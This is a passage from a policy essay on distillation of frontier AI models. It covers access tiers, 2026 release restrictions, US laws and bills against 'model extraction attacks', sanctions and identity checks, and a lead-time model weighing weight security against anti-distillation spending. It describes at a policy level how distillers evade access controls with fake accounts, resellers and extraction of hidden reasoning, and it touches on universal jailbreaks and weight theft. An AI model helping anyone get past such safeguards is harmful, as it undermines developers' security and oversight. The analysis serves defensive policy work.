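|---|---|
| The developer's staff only | Nothing, without an insider or a break-in |
| Selected partners | Whatever passes through a partner's account, if the distiller gets hold of one |
| Verified customers | Answers bought through people or companies that passed the check |
| The public, with filters | Ordinary answers in bulk, but few on the filtered subjects |
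| Anyone, with open weights | Everything, including full reasoning traces and probabilities |

A distiller could collect many of a model's outputs even if only a few partners had access to it. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distill R1 into smaller models. Someone who controlled one partner's account could collect that many in 80 days by sending 10,000 requests a day. Copying a narrow skill might take far fewer. With 6,000 examples, Gudibande's team closed almost two thirds of the gap between their model and the one it imitated on one factual test. But a developer with 50 partners can vet each one by hand and ask about odd traffic, which it can't do with a million customers.

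Keeping a model in-house stops distillation through the API but also hides the model from everyone else. Toner wants companies to disclose how much they use their own models to automate AI research, because a runaway acceleration could otherwise happen in secret.

### How developers limited access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could use its hacking skills to secure their own software. In June, it made Claude Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes fall between these two approaches. Customers who pass a check get help with sensitive work, which OpenAI withholds from the public.

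These measures are mainly meant to prevent misuse. A single answer, such as a working attack on a bank, can be enough to do harm, so the developer has to check the content of each request. Distillation is a different problem because it takes thousands of answers, most of them harmless, and the developer has to look at who is collecting them.

Fable's safeguards do more about the first problem than the second. Someone who asks for an attack gets the weaker model's reply. A distiller gets the same reply, which is worse training data for the student model on that subject. But Fable itself still answers ordinary coding questions. If Moonshot distilled it, as the White House claims, the safeguards didn't stop Moonshot from collecting those answers.

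Project Glasswing shut out nearly all distillers as a side effect, but the ability didn't stay scarce for long. By August, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos in one test, probably without much training on Mythos's answers. The partners still had about four months to fix flaws before then.

Identity checks help against both problems. However, a verified account also gives access to answers that a distiller can't get from the public model, so resellers would pay more for one. A developer would therefore have to keep monitoring customers after they passed the checks.

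But competition encourages wider release. Several companies decide what to release by considering how much a model would add to the existing risk from what is already available. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that more capable Chinese models raise that baseline, so an American developer can use them to justify a riskier release.

### Why the law protects the account better than the answers

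An access limit works better if there is a penalty for getting around it. The laws against theft of intellectual property fit distillation poorly, though American politicians often call it theft.

Copyright doesn't protect a model's answers, and Sokhansanj warns that a new right over them would let AI companies control what other people do with text the companies didn't write.

Ordinary answers aren't trade secrets either. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj discusses is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over mass scraping of online insurance quotes to proceed. Anyone could get a single quote, but the defendant had allegedly taken enough to reproduce a valuable part of a private database. The case also involved allegations of copied code. A chatbot has no comparable database of finished answers, because it generates each one on request.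 Toner mentions another possible argument, that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

Contract law looks more promising because terms of service generally forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the customer may be a fake identity or a reseller abroad. Lambert writes in Interconnects that companies have mostly not enforced this term. He knew of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a corporate account.

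That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as a law against entering computers, or parts of them, that are off limits, so breaking the terms of service generally doesn't violate it. Getting back in after a ban could. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public website. A developer that checks identities and bans offenders therefore has a better case than one that only forbids distillation in its terms.

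CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud. Enforcement is still hard. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation signed by Michael Kratsios. It commits the government to tell American companies who is distilling their models and how, to help them coordinate, and to work out best practices with them. It promises only to "explore a range of measures" on penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes this as groundwork that doesn't yet impose any penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and a link to chip controls. A commentary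 from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

Congress has a bill that goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, was the work of Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar, who introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. In the original text, a "model extraction attack" means taking a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model, in any of three ways:

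- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, from coordinated accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule.

The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers that serve them, and would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. That vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment, so a company that stopped by then would avoid it. The President could also freeze the assets of past offenders, but wouldn't have to. The Just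 Security article presents this discretion as a strength, because it leaves the government something to bargain with if a company agrees to stop.

The definition is broader than the speeches about China suggest. A French university that trained a model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms would qualify as an "entity of concern", but an American company that did the same would not, because the term covers only foreigners. The bill would therefore not penalize xAI for distilling OpenAI's models.

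In June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gives the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department. The House passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate still had to pass its own version before the two chambers could negotiate, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List. If Congress doesn't pass the measure before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

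A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. November's chip rule is binding but doesn't cover access to models.

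Companies also want legal protection to warn each other. Toner says they share some information about distillers under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but their lawyers advise them to limit what they share for fear of antitrust liability. The Act was due to expire in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026); the House defence bill would extend it to 2035. The Congressional Record shows that Senators Schiff and Banks filed an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks to the Senate's version of the bill. The Senate set the amendment aside at the time without debating it.

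### Sanctions and customer checks

Most of the other proposals aim at the distillers' access to American services and money.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to send a company chips and other controlled goods | May not cover answers from an API |
| Ban on AI services | Forbid Americans to sell AI services to named companies | Resellers hide the real buyer |
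| Full blocking sanctions | Freeze assets and stop most dealings with Americans | Could disrupt American firms that use the companies' open models |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Punish thieves and those who help them | Distillation may not count as trade-secret theft |
| Identity checks | Tie each account to a real customer | Resellers can use other people's accounts |

Adding MiniMax to the Entity List might not stop an American company from selling it Claude's answers because, CNAS explains, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as controlled items. The listing would hurt MiniMax mainly by making chips harder to get. CNAS wants the President to declare a national emergency over distillation and use emergency powers to ban AI services to named companies. It recommends full sanctions on the resellers first, and on the Chinese developers only if they continue distilling.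 That order makes sense because the developers depend on resellers for access.

Wildeford and Bearman favour using the Entity List and sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government first used in February 2026. They admit that treating distillation as theft of a trade secret would be a novel reading of that law. They also want AI companies to check customers' identities, as banks do, especially for heavy users. But checking only heavy users would miss distillers who spread their queries over thousands of accounts. Checking everyone would catch more distillers, but it would also put off more honest customers.

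### What access limits cost

The revenue a developer loses depends on how long it holds a model back. By Epoch AI's measure, open models in early 2026 matched closed ones after about four months on average. A developer that offers a model only to selected partners for the first two months would use up about half its lead before selling to the public. Rivals that train on the model's answers would also have to start two months later, but distillation seems to explain only part of their progress, so the developer would probably regain less than two months. The delay may still be worth the lost revenue for a model with an unusually dangerous skill.

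Researchers could lose access too. H.R. 8283 exempts training that the model's owner permits, which leaves the owner to decide who may study or build on its model. Verified access for universities would help if someone other than the owner could review refusals.

Privacy is a problem for any scheme that pools evidence. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes (short codes calculated from text) of suspicious prompts, so that they can spot similar requests without revealing what a customer wrote. It would also keep honest users' personal details out of the exchange. But American law restricts what providers may disclose about their customers, and how it applies here is unsettled. Distillers could also reword their prompts until the codes no longer matched.

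Lambert worries more about the effect on everyone else who distils. He says most start-ups and research groups smaller than xAI have very likely trained on Claude, GPT or Gemini outputs to some degree. He would call the Chinese campaigns "jailbreaking or abuse", because he objects to the false accounts and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. Defining the offence by the method of access would address much of his objection. The first two conditions in H.R. 8283 do this, but the third, breach of terms, would also cover ordinary distillation by foreigners.

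Toner objects to giving distillation priority over other threats. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of how it develops its technology. Shortly before her testimony in April 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the text that Moonshot and MiniMax got from Claude, though some of it may be useless for training. Staff who look for distillers can't spend that time looking for Chinese hackers who use the same models. She prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for all kinds of misuse. That arguably includes identity checks, but it excludes sanctions that apply only to distillation.

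Restricting access also gives a few companies more power. Sokhansanj argues that AI developers learned from everyone else's writing, open software and research, and shouldn't get broad rights to stop others learning from their models. Staged release adds to developers' power because they choose which organisations get the strongest tools first. A temporary limit on one dangerous skill, with published criteria for who gets access, concentrates much less power than a property right over every answer a model gives.

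Even the effect on China is disputed. Representative Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, fears that Chinese companies will save money by distilling and then overtake American ones that have spent too much. Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes, suggests that Chinese companies depend too much on distillation, and that taking it away would force them to learn the techniques they need to lead. Neither has much evidence, but if Xu is right, access limits may slow Chinese companies now and make them stronger rivals later.

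### Models that no access rule reaches

None of these measures applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. If Moonshot distilled Claude to build Kimi K3, other developers can now learn from K3 without an American account. The Just Security article cites research that found abilities spreading this way among Chinese laboratories, a spread that sanctions on particular companies can't easily stop. Lambert says the American company Nvidia, in turn, distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open models.

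A government could try to restrict the open models themselves. Lambert doubts that any law would ban them outright, but fears that legal uncertainty could drive American academics and small companies away from them. He estimates that building replacements that people adopt would take at least six months. A ban in the United States wouldn't remove the copies already on other people's machines.

Access limits can therefore protect only capabilities that open models lack. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether open models already provide the same dangerous help, and whether distillation adds to it. Those results should come before any permanent restriction. In the meantime, limited release makes most sense for a new hacking or weapons-related skill that few honest customers need. Any such limit needs a review date, because an open model may have the same skill within months.

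## How much weight security should a dangerous capability require if rivals can distill?

Weight security is justified to the extent that a stolen copy would give attackers something they couldn't soon get another way. Distillation can reduce what attackers gain from theft, but only if outsiders can query the model. AI companies' published safety rules mostly base security requirements on how dangerous a model is, and seldom on how else a rival could get the same ability.

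### What the rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, links weight security to capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table gives the recommendations for the industry. (A further threshold concerns sabotage by the models themselves.)

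| What the model can do | Recommended protection of the weights |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Roughly SL4 (against standard operations by leading state hackers) |
| Replace Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

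But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations if other companies don't, because a company that slowed down for safety might let less careful rivals take the lead. For models that could help develop new weapons, it promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, points out that Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company. For models that automate research, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects without naming a level they must reach.

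Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as AI Lab Watch describes it, recommended security levels from about SL2 to about SL4. The highest was for models that do AI research with hardly any human involvement. DeepMind stressed that these were only recommendations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards are in place. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. AI Lab Watch found the security standard for High too vague to show which attackers it should stop, and guessed that it came to SL2 or slightly better. At that time, OpenAI hadn't defined the security standard for Critical.

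The question is now urgent for OpenAI, which announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, because of its hacking ability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Companies also have to fit their frameworks to new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) separately describes how its practices align with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its alignment with both.

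Anthropic's basic security standard included a commitment to protect models against distillation until October 2024. The company said it dropped the commitment because the models stored under that standard hadn't reached a harmful threshold, but that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". Its models have since become far more capable, yet the current policy mentions distillation only in its record of past changes. None of the security controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024 is aimed at distillation. They include fake weight files to trap intruders and a rule that several people must approve access to the real ones.

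The current policy may still cover distillation indirectly. Anthropic wants developers to argue that neither theft of the weights nor use of their products would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Training a dangerous student model through the API is arguably a use of the product. But the measures Anthropic suggests for products deal with jailbreaks and breaches of its usage policy, and a distiller could ask thousands of harmless questions without appearing to attempt either.

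Anthropic has already reasoned that theft can matter less when there is another route to a model. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. For biological weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to cause this. AI Lab Watch objected that many outsiders can hack an insider, so security that doesn't stop insiders won't stop those outsiders either. A similar caution applies to distillation, which makes theft less important only for attackers who are able to distill.

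### How RAND treats attacks through queries

RAND's 2024 study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights, which formally includes distillation. It groups distillation with parameter extraction, as attacks that yield the weights "or a functional equivalent". But it excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, and in practice a distiller with a paid account is hard to tell from any other customer who misuses an API.

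By RAND's scores, defences against an attack belong at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Criminal syndicates and insiders scored above 1 for distillation but not for extraction, so defences against distillation belong at SL3 at the latest, while those against extraction can start at a higher level. RAND was cautious about relying on the extraction result. It cites an old mobile-phone algorithm designed to keep its key secret, but anyone who queried it often enough could recover the key.

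Anyone who uses RAND's levels in a rule therefore has some basis for counting distillation as a security failure. Deciding when that failure has happened is harder than it is for weight theft, because an attacker either has the weight file or doesn't, while a student model can be anything from useless to as good as its teacher.

### The argument for spending less

The argument against more weight security is that attackers can get the capability through distillation anyway, so extra security does little to keep it from them.

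The main purpose of weight security is to keep a capability from attackers, but the same controls also make it harder to steal research methods or tamper with the model. Anthropic's policy treats unauthorised modification as a danger alongside theft. A rival who distilled the model perfectly still couldn't alter the original, which millions of people use.

Distillation gives attackers a model's capability without its weights only if they can query the model and train a student on its outputs. Other attackers may get the capability later. If a company distills the model and publishes the student's weights, a terrorist group can download them for free. The capability of a model on sale therefore becomes available to more attackers over time, even if its own weights stay secure.

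Weight security can still be valuable when distillation eventually delivers the capability, because it delays attackers' access. If a distilled model with the capability appears after nine months, security that held for those nine months kept the capability from thieves for as long as weight security could. The value of that delay depends on what an attacker could have done in the meantime.

### Nine months for a thief

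Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months and then releases it. A rival trains its own model on the released model's answers and matches it six months after the release. A thief who copied the weights on the first day would have a nine-month lead over the rival, while one who copied them on the day of release would have a six-month lead. If the company never releases the model, distillation never ends the thief's lead, although other developers' own research eventually will.

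Let $h$ be the months of internal use, $d$ the months from release until the student matches the model, and $t$ the month of the theft. Then

$$\text{thief's lead}=h+d-t$$

The next table keeps the three months of internal use and changes the rival's speed.

| Months for the rival to match the model after release | Theft on the first day | Theft at release | Theft three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
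| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

Researchers have measured lags of four to ten months, depending on the skill, which fall within this range. These lags also reflect the followers' own research, so distillation may account for only part of the followers' speed.

Faster distillation by a rival shortens the thief's lead and increases the share of it that comes from the period before release. That period accounts for only a fifth of the lead from a theft on the first day if the rival needs 12 months to distill the model, but half if the rival needs three. As distillation improves, the months before release therefore become a larger part of what weight security protects.

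Keeping a model internal for longer also gives thieves more time to steal its weights. If the chance of theft is 2% a month, it is about 6% over three months and 22% over a year.

### When the student learns only part

So far the student has matched the model completely. Let $s$ be the share of the ability that it actually gets, and $r$ the month in which rivals would have reached the full ability through their own research. Until the student arrives, the thief has the whole advantage. After that, the thief keeps the part the student lacks, until month $r$:

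$$V=(h+d-t)+(1-s)(r-h-d)$$

$V$ counts months of full advantage, so two months at half the advantage count as one. If rivals would have needed 18 months on their own, the example gives these values.

| Share of the ability that the student gets | Theft on the first day | Theft in month three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 6 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| None, or the model is never released | 18 | 15 |

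The share of the teacher's capability that a student has should be measured by what someone could do with the student. For weapons, that may be far less than its test scores suggest, because one mistake can spoil the instructions. For hacking, it may be more, because a student that breaks into computers half as often as its teacher may only need twice as many attempts, so its practical share could be close to 100%.

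The time rivals would need to develop the capability on their own matters just as much. If they would need nine months, stealing the weights on the first day saves them nine months, however much a distilled model learns and even if the company never releases the original. Hacking may be such a capability, since Z.AI apparently taught GLM-5.3 much of its hacking skill through practice. In that case, weight security can protect only a short lead because rivals can soon develop the skill without distillation.

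### When to spend on access instead

A company can spend its next million dollars on guarding the file or on making the API harder to distill. To compare them, take one rival that is able to do both, and let $p$ be the chance that it steals the weights. The expected number of months in which it has the ability, before it would have developed it independently, is

$$E=p(r-t)+(1-p)\,s\,(r-h-d)$$

If the theft succeeds, the rival has the full ability from month $t$. If the theft fails, the rival has to make do with a student from month $h+d$. Lowering the chance of theft by $\Delta p$ saves $\Delta p\times V$ months, and delaying the student by $\Delta d$ months saves $(1-p)\times s\times\Delta d$. For two projects that cost the same, access is the better buy when

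$$(1-p)\,s\,\Delta d>\Delta p\,V$$

Suppose the chance of a first-day theft is 20% and rivals, as before, need 18 months to develop the capability on their own. A security project would cut the chance of theft to 10%, while an access project, such as identity checks, would delay the student model by two months.

| Situation | Months saved by the security project | Months saved by the access project |
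|---|---|---|
| Internal use for three months, student six months after release with 80% of the ability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Immediate release, student after three months with 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| As in the top row, but filters hold the student to 20% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The company never releases the model | 1.8 | None |

Spending on protecting access to the model is slightly better than spending on securing its weights in the top row of the table, and twice as good if the company releases the model immediately. Securing the weights is the better use of the money when filters withhold most of the capability, because a thief who steals the weights gets the capability that the filters withhold. Making the API harder to distill does nothing for a model that stays in-house.

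Which project saves more time also depends on the starting chance of theft. If that chance were 50% in the top row and the security project cut it to 40%, the security project would still save 1.1 months, but the access project would save only 0.8. The two projects save the same amount of time when the starting chance is about a third. A company with poor security should therefore fix that before it spends much on preventing distillation, since a rival that already has the weights doesn't need the model's answers to copy it.

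These figures are assumptions. People outside the companies don't know the chance of a theft, and even the companies probably don't know how many months an identity check would delay a distiller. The rankings for filtered and unreleased models are more dependable than the close result in the top row.

AI Lab Watch thinks a company would need a couple of years to build security at SL5, the highest level, and that running it would slow development. A company therefore has to decide now whether to build it, for models it can only guess at, because waiting until it has a model worth that much protection will be too late. It can tighten customer checks much faster.

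### Models that speed up AI research

Counting months understates what a thief gains from a model that does AI research, because the thief can use it to build better models. AI Lab Watch estimates that a model that made a company's staff ten times as fast would make overall progress only about three times as fast, since computing power limits research more than labour does. In nine months at that speed, a thief would make 27 months of ordinary progress, 18 more than without the model. A thief with fewer chips than the owner would gain less, but its discoveries would remain useful after a distiller caught up with the stolen model.

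AI Lab Watch fears that if rivals can immediately steal a powerful AI model, its developer can't slow down for safety without losing the race. It therefore calls SL3 or SL4 security very inadequate for powerful AI. The lead-time model supports this view for a research model kept in-house, because stealing one gives the thief the longest and most valuable advantage. It gives much less support for requiring SL5 for a model that anyone can already query.

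This question became practical on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that reach this threshold, which it counts as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. It based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On this reasoning, the models that most need SL4 are ones that no distiller has yet been able to query.

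METR, an independent evaluator that saw private data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. AP (2026) reports that an independent analysis found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-month lead contains about as much progress as a 12-month lead used to.

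Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If the company continues to use such models internally, theft becomes the main way for a rival to get them. In the example with an 80% student, each month of delay adds 0.8 months to the advantage of someone who stole the weights on the first day. This is a good reason to use the pause to improve the security of the weights. It is not an argument against pausing, because each month of delay also holds back the student by a month.

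### If states can steal the weights anyway

The reverse argument starts from RAND's judgement that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. If the strongest states can steal the weights when they want them enough, identity checks and staged releases may only burden honest customers.

If such a state has a 90% chance of stealing the weights, delaying an 80% student by two months saves only 0.16 months on average, about five days.

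But the chance is unlikely to be that high for every model at every company. RAND notes that even the most advanced states seldom carry out their most demanding operations, so they have to choose their targets. A government that steals a model also has a strong reason not to share it, because sharing it would expose the theft. Companies accused of distillation, by contrast, often publish the weights of their student models. Access limits can therefore keep a capability from criminals and smaller states for some months, even if one large state already has it.

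The reverse argument is most convincing for AI research ability. Few groups have the chips to use it at scale, so the main worry is a powerful state, and restricting honest researchers does little to stop a state that has the weights. The argument is least convincing for biological weapons, where a small group could do enormous harm and limits on access also stop people from asking the model directly.

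Anthropic's policy suggests another way to reduce the need for security. Developers in a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the regime included the strongest states, a company would need to defend only against those outside it. But members would have to trust each other's safeguards, and AI Lab Watch points out that companies can't easily show how secure they are.

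### Rules that loosen when rivals catch up

Distillation can also weaken the companies' own rules. The 2025 versions that AI Lab Watch quotes allowed all three to do less if competitors didn't take similar precautions. OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards after confirming that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

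Anthropic's 2026 policy has a procedure for this kind of reasoning. If the company wants to go ahead in a dangerous situation mainly because other developers' models already pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must then approve the risk report.

The competitor's model might have been distilled from the company's own. A developer that did little to stop distillation could then cite that model as a reason to guard its weights less. The argument has some merit, because securing the weights protects nobody from an ability that anyone can download. But it applies only to the specific dangerous ability that the competitor's model has, and only to models no better at it. The company's next model, still in testing, needs its own assessment because no competitor has seen any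 of its outputs.
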